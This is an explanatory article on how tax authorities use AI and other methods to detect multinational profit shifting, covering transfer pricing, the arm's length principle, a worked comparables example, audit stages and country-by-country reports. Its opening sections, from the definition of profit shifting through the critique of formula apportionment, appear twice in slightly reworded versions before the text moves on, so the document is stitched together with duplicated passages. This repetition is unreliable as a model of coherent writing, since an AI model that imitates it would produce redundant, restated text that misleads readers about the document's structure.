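# AI tools that tax authorities use on multinational profit shifting, and the audit decisions left to human officials

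## What is profit shifting, and why is it hard to prove?

A multinational group is a set of companies in different countries under one parent company. The group runs as a single business, but each country separately taxes the companies in its territory on the profit each one reports. The companies constantly do business with each other. For example, one might make the goods, another own the brand, and another sell in a particular market. Godoy (2025), in *Study on Artificial Intelligence Applied to Transfer Pricing*, a working paper for the Inter-American Center of Tax Administrations (CIAT), cites estimates that between 30% and 50% of world trade happens inside such groups. The group itself sets the price of each internal deal, called the transfer price. Profit shifting means arranging these deals so that the group reports profit in a low-tax country instead of where it earned it.

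Tax authorities audit multinational groups to find profit shifting and collect the missing tax. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to choose which companies to examine and to go through the files. How much the software can help depends on what officials have to prove. In a profit shifting case, that is usually an estimate of the price two companies would have agreed on if they were unrelated, and rarely a plain fact.

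### How profit moves

In an invented example, a group makes headphones. Its distributor sells them to shops in a country that taxes profit at 25%, and a sister company is in a country that taxes it at 5%. *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, sorts the ways of moving profit between two such companies into three categories.

The simplest way to shift profit is through the price of goods and services. If a company sells headphones to a distributor in the same group and charges 20 million too much for a year's stock, the distributor's profit falls by 20 million and the seller's rises by the same amount. The group's total profit before tax is unchanged, but if the seller's tax rate is 20 percentage points lower than the distributor's, the group pays 4 million less tax.

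The group can also shift profit through patents and brands. It transfers the headphone brand to the sister company, which then charges the distributor for using the name. A 4% royalty on annual sales of 500 million shifts 20 million a year to the sister company, while the designers and marketing staff who built the brand can stay where they are.

Loans can also shift profit. The sister company lends the distributor 400 million at 10% when a bank would have charged 5%. The distributor deducts the extra interest, another 20 million, from its profit at home.

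### How much profit moves

Economists have to infer the total, because companies don't report shifted profit in their accounts. Gidron and his co-authors do it by comparing foreign-owned companies in tax havens with local companies there. In 2015 foreign-owned companies in Ireland reported about 8 euros of profit for every euro of wages, and local companies about 0.50. The economists assume that the two ratios would be equal without profit shifting, so they count the difference, about 7.50 euros per euro of wages, as shifted profit. Across all the havens on their list, they estimate that multinationals shifted $1,038 billion of profit in 2023, or 34% of everything these companies earned outside their home countries. They estimate the lost tax at 7.6% of the world's corporate tax receipts.

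The estimate depends heavily on this assumption, which could be wrong because a foreign-owned factory might simply be better than a local one. Two checks support it. Differences in capital, industry and research spending do not explain the gap. Unusually large payments of royalties, fees and interest from high-tax countries to havens also added up to $649 billion in 2015, close to the method's separate estimate of $616 billion in excess profit. The method is less useful for identifying causes. The shifted share of foreign profits has fallen slightly from 36% in 2015, but American companies account for the whole decline. Among companies with headquarters elsewhere, the share rose from 27% in 2018 to 31% in 2023.

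Other estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things. An older World Economic Forum article, *Countries lose an estimated $125 billion in tax revenue each year*, bases its figure on the finding that reported profits are systematically lower in countries that receive more of their investment through tax havens. *The State of Tax Justice 2025* (2025), by the campaign group Tax Justice Network, puts lost corporate tax at $1.7 trillion between 2016 and 2021, or roughly $280 billion a year, more than twice the older figure. *A 500-billion-dollar decision for the world* (Schultz and Cobham, 2026), a draft study for the same organisation, gives a range of $300 billion to more than $500 billion a year. However, that range is the extra tax governments would collect if they taxed each multinational group as a single unit, which is a different quantity from the tax now lost to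 shifting.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that writes much of the international tax rulebook, gives the most cautious assessment. It uses country-by-country reports, in which large groups list their profit, tax and staff for each country. Its *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026), which covers almost 9,400 groups, finds only "suggestive evidence" that profits and activity are in different places. Some indicators have risen slightly but remain below earlier peaks, and the OECD adds that inflation in 2023 may have affected the data.

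So the sum is probably large, but nobody knows it to within a factor of two. It is also estimated for whole countries, so an inspector cannot use Ireland's ratio of profits to wages to calculate what a headphone company owes in tax.

### The arm's length principle

To change one company's tax, an official needs a standard for what its transfer prices should have been. Almost everywhere, that standard is the arm's length principle, under which a transfer price should match what independent companies would have agreed. The OECD (2025) counts 117 jurisdictions, representing 96% of world GDP, that have written the principle into law.

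US tax officials may correct a company's income whether it was misstated "by inadvertence or design", according to the regulations in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its federal rules. They therefore do not need to prove that managers intended to shift profits, but they must still work out what independent companies would have agreed to, and often no comparable deal exists. The OECD's *Transfer Pricing Guidelines* (2022) describe transfer pricing as "not an exact science". The guidelines acknowledge that multinational groups make deals that independent companies seldom make, that data on outside companies may be confidential or incomplete, and that some industries may have no independent companies left to compare.

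Brands and patents are the hardest to price, because a valuable brand has no close equivalent. Gidron and colleagues doubt that the arm's length principle is even well defined for many such deals. Loans are easier. US rules on lending within a group, in the eCFR's *Determination of taxable income in specific situations*, call for interest at an arm's length rate, and lenders publish plenty of data on what borrowers with a given credit rating pay. But the data will probably yield "a range of rates" rather than a single market rate, according to the OECD, as quoted in International Tax Review's *The OECD releases final TP guidance on financial transactions*.

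### A distributor with a thin margin

The headphone distributor in the earlier example has sales of 500 million. It pays its sister company 435 million for the headphones and spends 60 million on staff, warehouses and advertising, which leaves 5 million of profit, a margin of 1%. No independent company sells these headphones, so an official cannot look up a market price for them. The official can instead compare the distributor's profit with that of comparables, which here are independent distributors that do similar work.

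Suppose the search finds seven comparable companies, with profit margins of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8%. The middle range, which leaves out roughly the lowest and highest quarter, runs from 3 to 7%, and the median is 5%. The official would have no ground for a change if the distributor's margin were within that range, but it earned only 1%. Under the US rules, the official then ordinarily adjusts the margin to the median. A 5% margin on sales of 500 million is 25 million, so the official adds 20 million to the reported profit of 5 million. At a tax rate of 25%, the company owes 5 million more in tax. The adjustment implies that the distributor should have paid 415 million for its headphones.

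Suppose the company points out that the two most profitable of the seven comparables own brands, which its distributor does not. If the official accepts that and drops them, the median falls to 4% and the adjustment to 15 million. An official who instead drops the two least profitable comparables as unsuitable can raise the adjustment. If the company persuades everyone to replace the top two with one distributor that earned 0.5% and another that lost 1%, its own 1% falls within the range and the case ends.

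| Comparables in the set | Middle range | Median | Adjustment | Extra tax at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven (2 to 8%) | 3 to 7% | 5% | 20 million | 5 million |
| Without the two most profitable | 3 to 5% | 4% | 15 million | 3.75 million |
| Without the two least profitable | 5 to 7% | 6% | 25 million | 6.25 million |
| Top two replaced by 0.5% and −1% | 0.5 to 5% | 3% | none | none |

Nobody in this example has lied or made an arithmetical mistake. Rules about which companies may go in the set constrain both sides. Under the OECD guidelines, neither an official nor a company may exclude a comparable just because its result looks extreme or it loses money. There has to be a defect in the comparison, such as the brands above, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a defect. Godoy lists the five things to compare: the product or service, the work each company does with its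 assets and risks, the contract terms, the business strategy and the state of the market. The OECD accepts that the choice will always involve subjective judgement, though that judgement can be made more transparent. It also warns against sophisticated adjustments that make the result look more scientific than it is.

The official US examples in the eCFR's *Comparable profits method* use three years of results to decide whether to adjust a distributor's profit, but only the audited year to set the size of the adjustment. In one example, an American distributor loses $4,600 in the audited year but has an average profit of $20,000 over three years. The middle range for ten independent distributors starts at $19,760, so the distributor passes by $240 and owes nothing. In the next example, the distributor's three-year average is zero, so it fails the test. The official then calculates the adjustment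 using the independent distributors' median for the audited year, $14,250, which is below the bottom of the range used in the test.

Countries disagree on how to draw the range. The accounting firm Crowe, in *Taxpayers must adapt to arm's-length range's varying local rules*, notes that the US calculates quartiles slightly differently from the usual spreadsheet function. On the seven margins above, the spreadsheet function would give 3.5 to 6.5%, so a distributor earning 3.2% would fail under it but pass under the US formula. Canada uses the full range, here 2 to 8%, while India, Malaysia and some others use narrower bands. The tax news site RegFollower reports that neither UK law nor the OECD guidelines make the middle range compulsory, so British officials have no fixed formula.

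Critics see these problems as a reason to give up on comparables. Schultz and Cobham call separate companies trading at arm's length a fiction. They would start from the group's worldwide profit and divide it by a formula, so that a country with 10% of the group's staff and 10% of its sales would tax 10% of the profit. The OECD has long rejected this approach. Countries would have to agree on one formula, each would press for the factors that favour it, and groups could shift sales or assets to suit the formula just as they now shift profit. The first objection seems stronger. Governments are arguing about this issue in the negotiations for a United Nations tax convention, and until they settle it, officials have to keep using comparables.

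## What is profit shifting, and why is it hard to prove?

A multinational group is a set of companies in different countries under one parent company. The group runs as a single business, but each country separately taxes the companies in its territory on the profit each one reports. The companies constantly deal with each other. For example, one may make the goods, another may own the brand, and a third may sell in a particular market. Godoy (2025), in *Study on Artificial Intelligence Applied to Transfer Pricing*, a working paper for the Inter-American Center of Tax Administrations (CIAT), cites estimates that 30 to 50% of world trade takes place inside such groups. Each internal deal has a price, called the transfer price, which the group sets itself. Profit shifting means arranging these deals so that the group reports profit in a low-tax country instead of where it earned it.

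Tax authorities audit multinational groups to find profit shifting and collect the missing tax. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of this work, chiefly to choose which companies to examine and to review the files. How much software can help depends on what an official has to prove. In a profit shifting case, that is usually an estimate of the price two companies would have agreed on if they were unrelated, rather than a plain fact.

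### How profit moves

A hypothetical multinational group makes headphones. Its distributor sells them to shops in a country that taxes profit at 25%, and a sister company is based in a country that taxes it at 5%. *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, sorts the ways of moving profit between two such companies into three categories.

The simplest way to shift profit is through the price of goods and services. If the sister company supplies the headphones and charges 20 million too much for a year's stock, the distributor's profit falls by 20 million and the sister company's rises by the same amount. The group's total profit before tax is unchanged, but its tax bill is 4 million lower.

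A group can also shift profit through patents and brands. It transfers the headphone brand to the sister company, which then charges the distributor for using the name. On sales of 500 million, a 4% royalty moves 20 million a year, even if the designers and marketing staff who built the brand stay where they are.

Loans can also shift profit. Suppose the sister company lends the distributor 400 million at 10% when a bank would have charged 5%. The extra interest comes to another 20 million, which the distributor deducts from its profit at home.

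### How much profit moves

Economists have to infer how much profit is shifted, because company accounts don't list it. Gidron and colleagues compare foreign-owned companies in tax havens with local companies in the same places. In 2015, foreign-owned companies in Ireland reported about 8 euros of profit for every euro of wages, while local companies reported about 0.50. The economists assume the two ratios would be equal without profit shifting, so they count the difference of about 7.50 euros as shifted. Across all the havens on their list, they estimate that $1,038 billion of profit was shifted in 2023, or 34% of the profit multinationals earned outside their home countries. They estimate the lost tax at 7.6% of the world's corporate tax receipts.

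The method depends heavily on this assumption, and a foreign-owned factory might simply be better than a local one. But differences in capital, industry and research spending do not explain the gap. A second estimate by the economists who developed the method, based on unusually large payments of royalties, fees and interest from high-tax countries to havens, also supports the assumption. It came to $649 billion for 2015, close to their $616 billion estimate of excess profit. The trend is harder to interpret. The shifted share of foreign profits has fallen a little from 36% in 2015, but among companies with headquarters outside the US it rose from 27% in 2018 to 31% in 2023.

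Other estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things. An older World Economic Forum article, *Countries lose an estimated $125 billion in tax revenue each year*, bases its figure on a comparison showing that countries that receive more of their investment through tax havens report systematically lower profits. *The State of Tax Justice 2025* (2025), by the campaign group Tax Justice Network, puts lost corporate tax at $1.7 trillion between 2016 and 2021, roughly $280 billion a year and more than twice the older figure. *A 500-billion-dollar decision for the world*, a draft study by Schultz and Cobham (2026) for the same organisation, gives a range of $300 billion to more than $500 billion a year, but this is the extra tax governments would collect if they switched to taxing each group as a single unit, not the tax they now lose to shifting.

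The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that writes many of the international tax rules, is more cautious. Its *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026) uses country-by-country reports, in which large multinational groups list their profit, tax and staff in each country. From reports covering almost 9,400 groups, the OECD finds only "suggestive evidence" that profits and activity are in different places. Some of its indicators have risen slightly but remain below earlier peaks, and the OECD adds that inflation in 2023 may have distorted the data.

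The amount of profit shifted is probably large, but nobody knows it to within a factor of two. The estimates also cover whole countries, so an inspector cannot use Ireland's ratio of profits to wages to calculate what one headphone company owes in tax.

### The arm's length principle

To change one company's tax, an official needs a standard for what its transfer prices should have been. Almost everywhere, that standard is the arm's length principle, under which a transfer price should match what independent companies would have agreed. According to the OECD (2025), 117 jurisdictions with 96% of world GDP have written the principle into their law.

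In the United States, tax officials do not have to prove that a company shifted profit on purpose. The regulations in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its federal rules, let them correct a company's income whether the error arose "by inadvertence or design". The harder problem is that there is often no deal between independent companies to compare with the group's own. The OECD (2022) calls transfer pricing "not an exact science" in its *Transfer Pricing Guidelines*. It acknowledges that groups make deals that independent companies seldom make, that data on outside companies may be confidential or incomplete, and that some industries may have no independent companies left to compare.

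Brands and patents are the hardest to price, since a valuable brand is unlike any other. Gidron and colleagues doubt that the arm's length principle even has a clear meaning for many such deals. Loans are easier because there is public data on what borrowers with a given credit rating pay. US rules on lending within a group, in the eCFR's *Determination of taxable income in specific situations*, call for interest at an arm's length rate. Even so, the OECD expects the data to yield "a range of rates" rather than a single market rate, in a passage that appears in International Tax Review's *The OECD releases final TP guidance on financial transactions*.

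### A distributor with a thin margin

The headphone distributor described earlier has sales of 500 million. It pays its sister company 435 million for the headphones and spends 60 million on staff, warehouses and advertising, which leaves 5 million of profit, a margin of 1%. No independent company sells these headphones, so an official cannot look up a market price for them. The official can instead compare the distributor's profit with the profits of comparables, in this case independent distributors that do similar work.

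Suppose the search produces seven comparable companies, with margins of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8%. The median is 5%, and the middle range, which leaves out roughly the lowest and highest quarter, runs from 3 to 7%. The official would have no ground for a change if the distributor's margin were within that range, but it is only 1%. Under the US rules, the official ordinarily adjusts the margin to the median. A 5% margin on sales of 500 million is 25 million, so the official adds 20 million to the reported profit, and at a tax rate of 25% the company owes 5 million more. By this calculation, the distributor should have paid 415 million for its headphones.

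The company might now object that the two most profitable of the seven comparables own brands, while its distributor does not. If the official agrees and drops them, the median falls to 4% and the adjustment to 15 million. An official who thinks the two least profitable comparables are the unsuitable ones can drop those instead, which raises the adjustment. If the company gets the top two replaced with one distributor that earned 0.5% and another that lost 1%, its distributor's 1% falls within the range and the case ends.

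| Comparables in the set | Middle range | Median | Adjustment | Extra tax at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven (2 to 8%) | 3 to 7% | 5% | 20 million | 5 million |
| Without the two most profitable | 3 to 5% | 4% | 15 million | 3.75 million |
| Without the two least profitable | 5 to 7% | 6% | 25 million | 6.25 million |
| Top two replaced by 0.5% and −1% | 0.5 to 5% | 3% | none | none |

Nobody in this case has lied or made an arithmetical mistake. Under the OECD guidelines, neither an official nor a company may throw out a comparable just because its result looks extreme or because it loses money. There has to be a defect in the comparison, such as the brands above, and somebody has to decide what counts as a defect. Godoy lists five things to compare: the product or service, the work each company does with its assets and risks, the contract terms, the business strategy and the state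 of the market. The OECD accepts that choosing comparables will always involve subjective judgement, though the judgement can be made more transparent, and it warns against sophisticated adjustments that give the result a false air of science.

In the official US examples in the eCFR's *Comparable profits method*, a three-year average determines whether a tax official adjusts a company's profit, but the audited year alone determines the size of the adjustment. In one example, an American distributor loses $4,600 in the audited year. Its average profit over three years is $20,000, just above $19,760, the bottom of the middle range for ten independent distributors, so the official makes no adjustment. In the next example, the distributor's three-year average is zero, which is below the range. The official then sets the adjustment using the independent distributors' results for the audited year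 alone. Their median that year was $14,250, which is below the bottom of the range used to test the distributor.

Countries disagree on how to draw the range. The accounting firm Crowe notes in *Taxpayers must adapt to arm’s-length range’s varying local rules* that the US calculates quartiles slightly differently from the usual spreadsheet function. On the seven margins above, the spreadsheet function would give a range of 3.5 to 6.5%, so a distributor earning 3.2% would fail, but it would pass under the US formula. Canada uses the full range, here 2 to 8%, while India, Malaysia and some others use narrower bands. The tax news site RegFollower reports that neither UK law nor the OECD guidelines require the middle range.

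Critics think these problems are a reason to give up on comparables. Schultz and Cobham call the idea of separate companies trading at arm's length a fiction. They would divide the group's worldwide profit by a formula, so that a country with 10% of the group's staff and 10% of its sales would tax 10% of the profit. The OECD rejects this. Countries would have to agree on one formula, each would press for the factors that favour it, and groups could shift sales or assets to suit the formula, much as they now shift profit. Governments are arguing over how to divide taxing rights in the current negotiations for a United Nations tax convention, and for now officials have to work with comparables.

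### The stages of a case

A case against the headphone distributor would go through risk assessment, audit selection, information requests, an adjustment, perhaps a penalty, then a settlement or a court case, and finally a negotiation between the two countries. Details vary from place to place. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, publishes its staff instructions, and the chapter on transfer pricing is *Development of IRC 482 Cases* (2023).

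In the risk assessment, a team that includes agents and an economist calculates the company's financial ratios over several years, compares them with the industry's, and reads old audit files, annual reports and the country-by-country report. A distributor earning 1% where others earn 5% would stand out. Industry averages and country-by-country reports can justify a closer look, but the IRS tells its staff that neither can support an adjustment on its own.

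Audit selection is the choice of which companies to examine and on which issues. It overlaps with risk assessment, because IRS teams keep assessing risk after an examination opens. They weigh what they might gain from pursuing an issue against the staff it would require. They also check whether the company has an advance pricing agreement, which settles its transfer pricing method with the tax authority beforehand. Some tax authorities elsewhere may have no specialists in international tax audits. In a 2023 survey that Godoy cites, only 75% of CIAT countries reported having them.

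Auditors next request information, starting with the company's transfer pricing documentation, the file in which it justifies its prices. A US company has 30 days to hand this over. It isn't required to have the file, but it risks penalties without one. Auditors can then ask for contracts, board minutes and emails between the affiliates. They can also interview managers and tour plants to learn what each company actually does and which risks it bears, because the choice of comparables depends on that.

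The team's economist writes up the analysis behind any adjustment. If the team wants to replace the method that the company documented, a review panel has to approve the change. Before the team sends a notice of the proposed adjustment, it asks the company to acknowledge the facts in writing if a dispute seems likely. The team also considers a penalty at this stage. A penalty applies only if the adjustment passes a threshold, and a company can avoid it by showing that it chose and applied its method reasonably. The IRS's public guide, *Transfer pricing examination process*, describes every case as unique and in need of "judgment and discretion".

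A company that disagrees can usually go to the IRS's appeals division, which may settle, and after that to court. This can take a very long time. Coca-Cola has fought the IRS for years over its prices with related foreign suppliers, and *Coca-Cola takes its fight with the IRS to federal appeals court* (Revell, 2026) puts the tax and interest at stake at about $20 billion. *11th Circ. Judges Question Coke's View Of IRS As Arbitrary* (Moses, 2026) reports that at the appeals court hearing in June 2026, the judges asked whether the IRS had acted arbitrarily in abandoning a position the company had relied on for decades. They were not yet discussing the right price.

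The last stage exists because an adjustment in one country does not automatically change the tax in the other. The sister company has already paid 5% on the disputed 20 million. Once the distributor's country adds the same 20 million to the distributor's profit, the group pays tax on it twice, and it can ask the two governments to negotiate under their tax treaty. Tax authorities opened more than 2,500 such transfer pricing cases in 2024, a record and 29% more than the year before, according to *OECD Reports Sharp Uptick In Transfer Pricing Dispute Cases* (Pinner, 2025). The OECD's *Tax certainty* (2025) reports that transfer pricing cases that ended in 2024 took 30.9 months on average. Across tax disputes of every kind, 76% were fully resolved and 4% ended without agreement.

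### The AI terms

Several of these stages involve ranking companies or reading documents in bulk, which are natural tasks for AI. Machine learning software works out its own rules from data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Developers can train it on past tax returns labelled with the result of each audit, so that it learns which features went with an adjustment. It then gives each new return a risk score, which ranks the return by how likely it is to be wrong. Without the audit results, the software can learn only what is usual among the returns. Anomaly detection works this way. It would flag the distributor's 1% margin, but a bad year could produce the same margin as an inflated price.

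A large language model is a machine learning system trained on enormous amounts of text. It can summarise a contract, answer questions about it or draft a letter, but it can also produce false statements in fluent prose. An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that carries out a task of several steps by itself, such as searching a database for comparables, reading their accounts and assembling a case file. Godoy proposes a modest use of such tools. In his pilot, AI reads the annual reports of possible comparables and looks for the five factors an analyst has to compare. He presents this research prototype as help for the analysts who do the comparing.

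## What do tax authorities know about a multinational before an audit begins?

For the headphone distributor in the earlier example, the data available to an AI tool that ranks companies by risk begins with the tax return, which lists the distributor's sales, costs and profit in one country. Some tax authorities also make companies declare their dealings with the rest of the group, including the interest and royalties they pay. From this information, an official could see that the distributor's margin was thin and how much it paid its sister company. The return would not show what the sister company earned on the deal or how many people work there.

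Tax authorities get some of their information from transfer pricing documentation. The OECD's standard has a master file, which describes the whole group's business, and a local file, which covers the local company's transactions with the rest of the group. Some tax authorities collect these files every year, while others ask for them only when something looks wrong. The group writes both files itself and has reason to present its prices favorably.

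The OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2017), a risk assessment handbook for tax authorities, also lists customs records, old audit files, foreign tax rulings, press reports and commercial databases as useful sources. Most of these cover one company or one deal at a time, so officials rely on the country-by-country report for an overview of the whole group.

### The country-by-country report

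Governments began exchanging country-by-country reports in June 2018, according to the OECD's *Country-by-country reporting for tax purposes*. A multinational group must produce one if its worldwide revenue reached €750 million in the previous year. The parent company files the report with its own tax authority, which passes it on to the other countries where the group operates. The first part of the report gives ten figures for each country.

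| Line | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Unrelated-party revenue | Revenue from outside customers |
| Related-party revenue | Revenue from other companies in the group |
| Total revenue | The sum of the two |
| Profit or loss before income tax | Accounting profit, before any adjustment for tax rules |
| Income tax paid | Cash paid during the year, including tax for earlier years |
| Income tax accrued | Tax charged on the current year's profit |
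| Stated capital | Money that shareholders have put into the companies |
| Accumulated earnings | Past profit that the companies have kept |
| Employees | Headcount, with or without contractors |
| Tangible assets | Buildings, machines and the like, but no cash, patents or brands |

The second part lists every company in the group and its main activities, such as manufacturing, selling, or holding patents and brands. The third is free text, where the group can explain anything that looks odd.

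Two countries exchange country-by-country reports only when both have the underlying treaty in force and have named each other as partners. RegFollower counts 115 jurisdictions that had signed the main exchange agreement by 29 May 2026. The OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through Country-by-Country Reporting* (2025) counts more than 4,900 working exchange relationships. Ireland exchanged data with 71 jurisdictions in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Irish Revenue Commissioners Annual Report 2025* (2026).

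### Public reports and the minimum tax return

The reports that governments exchange are confidential. The EU requires large groups to publish a shorter version for financial years that began on or after 22 June 2024, so many will publish their first one by the end of 2026. This includes groups from outside the EU with sizeable subsidiaries there, and *Public CbCR* (Sotillos Jaime and Derqui, 2026) explains how they can file in Luxembourg. Australia has a similar law.

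The EU's public version of the country-by-country report gives separate figures for each member state and for countries on the EU's list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions, but combines most of the rest of the world into one total. It also leaves out tangible assets and does not separate related-party revenue from other revenue. A tax authority that already receives the full report therefore learns little from the public one. Publication may improve the data, since companies have more reason to check figures that journalists will read. Klepacz (2026), in an article on Poland also called *Public CbCR*, advises groups to test their data and decide who is responsible for it.

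The newest source is the information return for the global minimum tax, a set of rules that let governments top up a large group's tax to 15% in any country where it pays less. In the return, the group shows how it calculated its tax rate in each country and any top-up it owes. The calculation starts from accounting profit and adjusts it under common rules, so the rate should be more reliable than one from a country-by-country report. The return does not show the prices of individual deals.

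Tax authorities are only starting to receive global minimum tax returns. Groups that use the calendar year had to file their first returns, for 2024, by 30 June 2026. RegFollower reports that 33 of the 37 countries with the rules in force for that year agreed to accept one central return per group, provided the country that receives it passes it on by 31 December 2026. PwC's *OECD attempts to address global minimum tax compliance concerns* (2026) attributes this partly to delays in some filing portals and exchange agreements. Greece's parliament sent the exchange agreement to committee only in mid-November, according to the Greek news site Enikos (*Βουλή*, 2026). Until the exchanges take place, many tax authorities will probably have only the returns that groups filed with them directly.

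Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* (2026) describes a revised return for financial years from 31 December 2025 onwards. It includes permanent safe harbours, which let a group skip the full calculation for a country if it passes a simpler test, so later returns may contain less detail than the first ones.

### Ratio tests

The OECD handbook lists 19 warning signs that an official can look for in a country-by-country report. Some need no arithmetic, such as a company that is not resident for tax anywhere. Most compare two figures, such as profit per employee or tax as a share of profit. The handbook sets no fixed limits, so officials judge a ratio against the group's other countries, the group as a whole, the industry, or the same country in earlier years.

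Suppose the headphone group's sister company has 10 staff and reports 200 million of profit, while a factory in a third country has 2,000 staff and reports 20 million. Each is the group's only company in its country, so each country's totals are that company's own figures. The factory sells everything it makes to the sister company, which resells to the group's distributors.

| | Sister company | Factory |
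|---|---|---|
| Employees | 10 | 2,000 |
| Revenue, all from the group | 1,000 million | 400 million |
| Profit before tax | 200 million | 20 million |
| Tangible assets | 4 million | 250 million |
| Tax accrued | 10 million | 5 million |
| **Profit per employee** | 20 million | 10,000 |
| **Profit as a share of revenue** | 20% | 5% |
| **Profit per 1 of tangible assets** | 50 | 0.08 |
| **Tax as a share of profit** | 5% | 25% |

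The sister company has 0.5% of the two companies' staff and 91% of their profit, so it earns 2,000 times as much profit per employee as the factory. It pays tax at a fifth of the factory's rate. Related-party revenue doesn't distinguish the two, because both sell only within the group. The handbook notes that factories often sell only within their group for ordinary commercial reasons.

The handbook's example uses an invented consumer goods group with 43 companies in 26 countries. Its sales and manufacturing companies in Asia-Pacific earn 3 to 5% on their revenue, but a purchasing company in "Country U" earns 58% and a marketing or distribution company in "Country Z" earns 29%. Both pay low tax, get almost all their revenue from the group, and are in countries where the group neither makes nor sells anything. Between 2016 and 2017 their margins rose while those of most of their neighbours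 fell. Each fact is weak evidence of profit shifting on its own, and the handbook tells officials to combine them.

None of this needs machine learning. A spreadsheet can calculate the ratios, though automation helps because some large countries expected to receive several thousand reports a year. The OECD has built software for this called the CbCR Tax Risk Evaluation and Assessment Tool (TREAT). The accounting firm KPMG describes it as one of two tools that help tax authorities analyse the reports, alongside a risk questionnaire. There is little public information about its tests or which authorities use it. The next section covers anomaly detection, which takes the same idea further.

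### False alarms

The sister company's 200 million could be legitimate. The company might have bought the headphone brand from an outside company at full market price, which would entitle it to the brand's income. The country-by-country report would not show the brand because it counts only tangible assets. Old machinery can also make profit look very large relative to assets, because accountants write down its value each year.

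Joint ventures can distort the figures more. Suppose 180 million of the sister company's profit is its share of the profit from a 3,000-employee venture with an outside firm. If the group prepares the report from its consolidated accounts, the report can include that 180 million in profit but leave out the venture's staff, revenue and factories. Without that share, the sister company's profit is 2 million per employee, which is still high but conceivable for ten people who manage a valuable brand.

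The group may also have sold a subsidiary during the year. The gain then counts as profit in the report, but the staff who left with the subsidiary do not count as employees. Or the sister company may rely on 300 contractors whom the group chose to leave out of its headcount, as the rules allow.

The factory's low profit may also have an innocent explanation. Assembling headphones for a fee could be a competitive business with thin margins, and new factories often lose money at first. The handbook suggests treating persistent losses as a warning sign only after excluding the first three years after a company starts or expands in a country.

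It also advises officials to check every automatic flag by hand and to improve the software by feeding false alarms back into it. In 2017, Spain planned to have its computers test more than 800 reports, after which a small selection team would look for false positives and make the main decision. The tests were meant to make the team's workload manageable, but they would also determine which groups it looked at closely. Software usually has trouble reading a group's free-text explanation, so the explanation can clear a company that the tests have flagged but is unlikely to expose one that they have passed.

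### Why a report cannot justify an adjustment

Suppose officials in the factory's country find no innocent explanation. They know the two companies' combined profit (220 million) and combined staff (2,010). If they split the profit by headcount, the sister company would keep about 1.1 million and the factory's country could tax the other 218.9 million, but international rules forbid using the report this way.

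Action 13 of an OECD and G20 project against profit shifting created country-by-country reports and the rules for using them. Governments may use the reports to assess the risk of profit shifting and, where appropriate, for economic statistics. The OECD's *BEPS Action 13 on Country-by-Country Reporting* (2017) reproduces the key rule that the information in a report on its own "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of whether transfer prices are right. Officials also may not calculate an adjustment by applying a formula to the report's figures. They need separate evidence, usually from comparables.

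Multinational companies had pressed for clear limits on how tax authorities use country-by-country reports. According to CMS Law-Now's *Appropriate Use of Country-by-Country Reports* (2017), the OECD published its guidance in response to "valid" concerns that tax authorities might misuse the data. The OECD also wanted limits because a report does not show which company in a country bears which risks or does which work, so an adjustment based on it alone could easily be wrong, and the group could pay tax twice on the same profit. The limits probably had a political purpose too, since most governments had rejected dividing profit by formula and the reports would have given any one of them the figures to do it on its own.

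A country that breaks the rule must promptly give up the adjustment when it negotiates with the other government. Its partners can also stop sending it reports after consulting it. Officials can still use the reports to open a case, plan an audit and ask questions, even about matters the reports did not flag. According to RegFollower, Sweden's written guidance expressly allows its tax agency to use them to select companies for audit. By the same logic, tax authorities may use software to rank groups by these ratios, but using it to turn the ratios into a new taxable profit would break the rule.

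How well countries follow the rule is harder to judge. In the 2025 review, 89 of 142 jurisdictions had sufficient safeguards, up from 84 a year earlier, according to *OECD Reports Record Progress in Global Country-by-Country Reporting Compliance for 2025* (Dancau, 2025). Many of the others may not receive country-by-country reports at all. Tax Notes has described growing reports of misuse, "or at least a misunderstanding of the data". The reviews look at a country's policies and controls, which are easier to check than an inspector's reasons for proposing an adjustment.

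### Gaps in the data

The report gives totals for each country, so one company's figures can obscure another's. If the headphone group opened a warehouse beside the sister company, with 400 staff and 5 million of profit, the country's profit per employee would fall from 20 million to 500,000, even though the sister company's deals had not changed. The report also does not list individual deals, so an official can see that the sister company received 1,000 million from the group, but not who paid it or for what.

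Comparing groups is even less reliable. One group may take its figures from its consolidated accounts and another from internal management accounts, and neither has to reconcile them with its published results. Some groups include revenue from transactions between their own companies in the same country, which inflates the total, while others are allowed to exclude it. The report also omits the group's industry. Tax authorities have found mistakes too, and RegFollower describes an updated OECD list of 28 recurring errors.

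Foreign tax authorities may not receive a multinational's country-by-country report until 15 months after the end of the year it covers. A group that uses the calendar year has until 31 December 2026 to file its report for 2025, and its home country has until 31 March 2027 to pass it on. In early December 2026, the newest report that most foreign tax authorities hold for such a group is therefore the one for 2024. A tax authority that assesses risk before companies file their returns has to use older reports and check its conclusions later.

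Some countries do not receive the reports. For 2026, Greece exchanges them with 58 jurisdictions under the main agreement and receives them from another 19 without sending any back, according to Mondaq's *April 2026 Monthly Tax Briefing* (2026). One of the 19, the Cayman Islands, has no corporate tax and little use for the reports. But the 19 also include Cameroon, Liberia and Papua New Guinea, which tax company profits.

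A country in this position could ask the local subsidiary for the group's report instead. The OECD's rules allow this only in limited circumstances, and the country must meet conditions on confidentiality, consistency and proper use. The Tax Justice Network objects that a developing country that asks outside these limits risks a bad review from the OECD. Companies have a fair interest in keeping these figures secret, but countries with the weakest tax administrations have the most trouble meeting the conditions and may have the most to gain from the reports. The OECD handbook cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that profit shifting costs developing countries 13% of their corporate tax revenue, compared with 5% worldwide.

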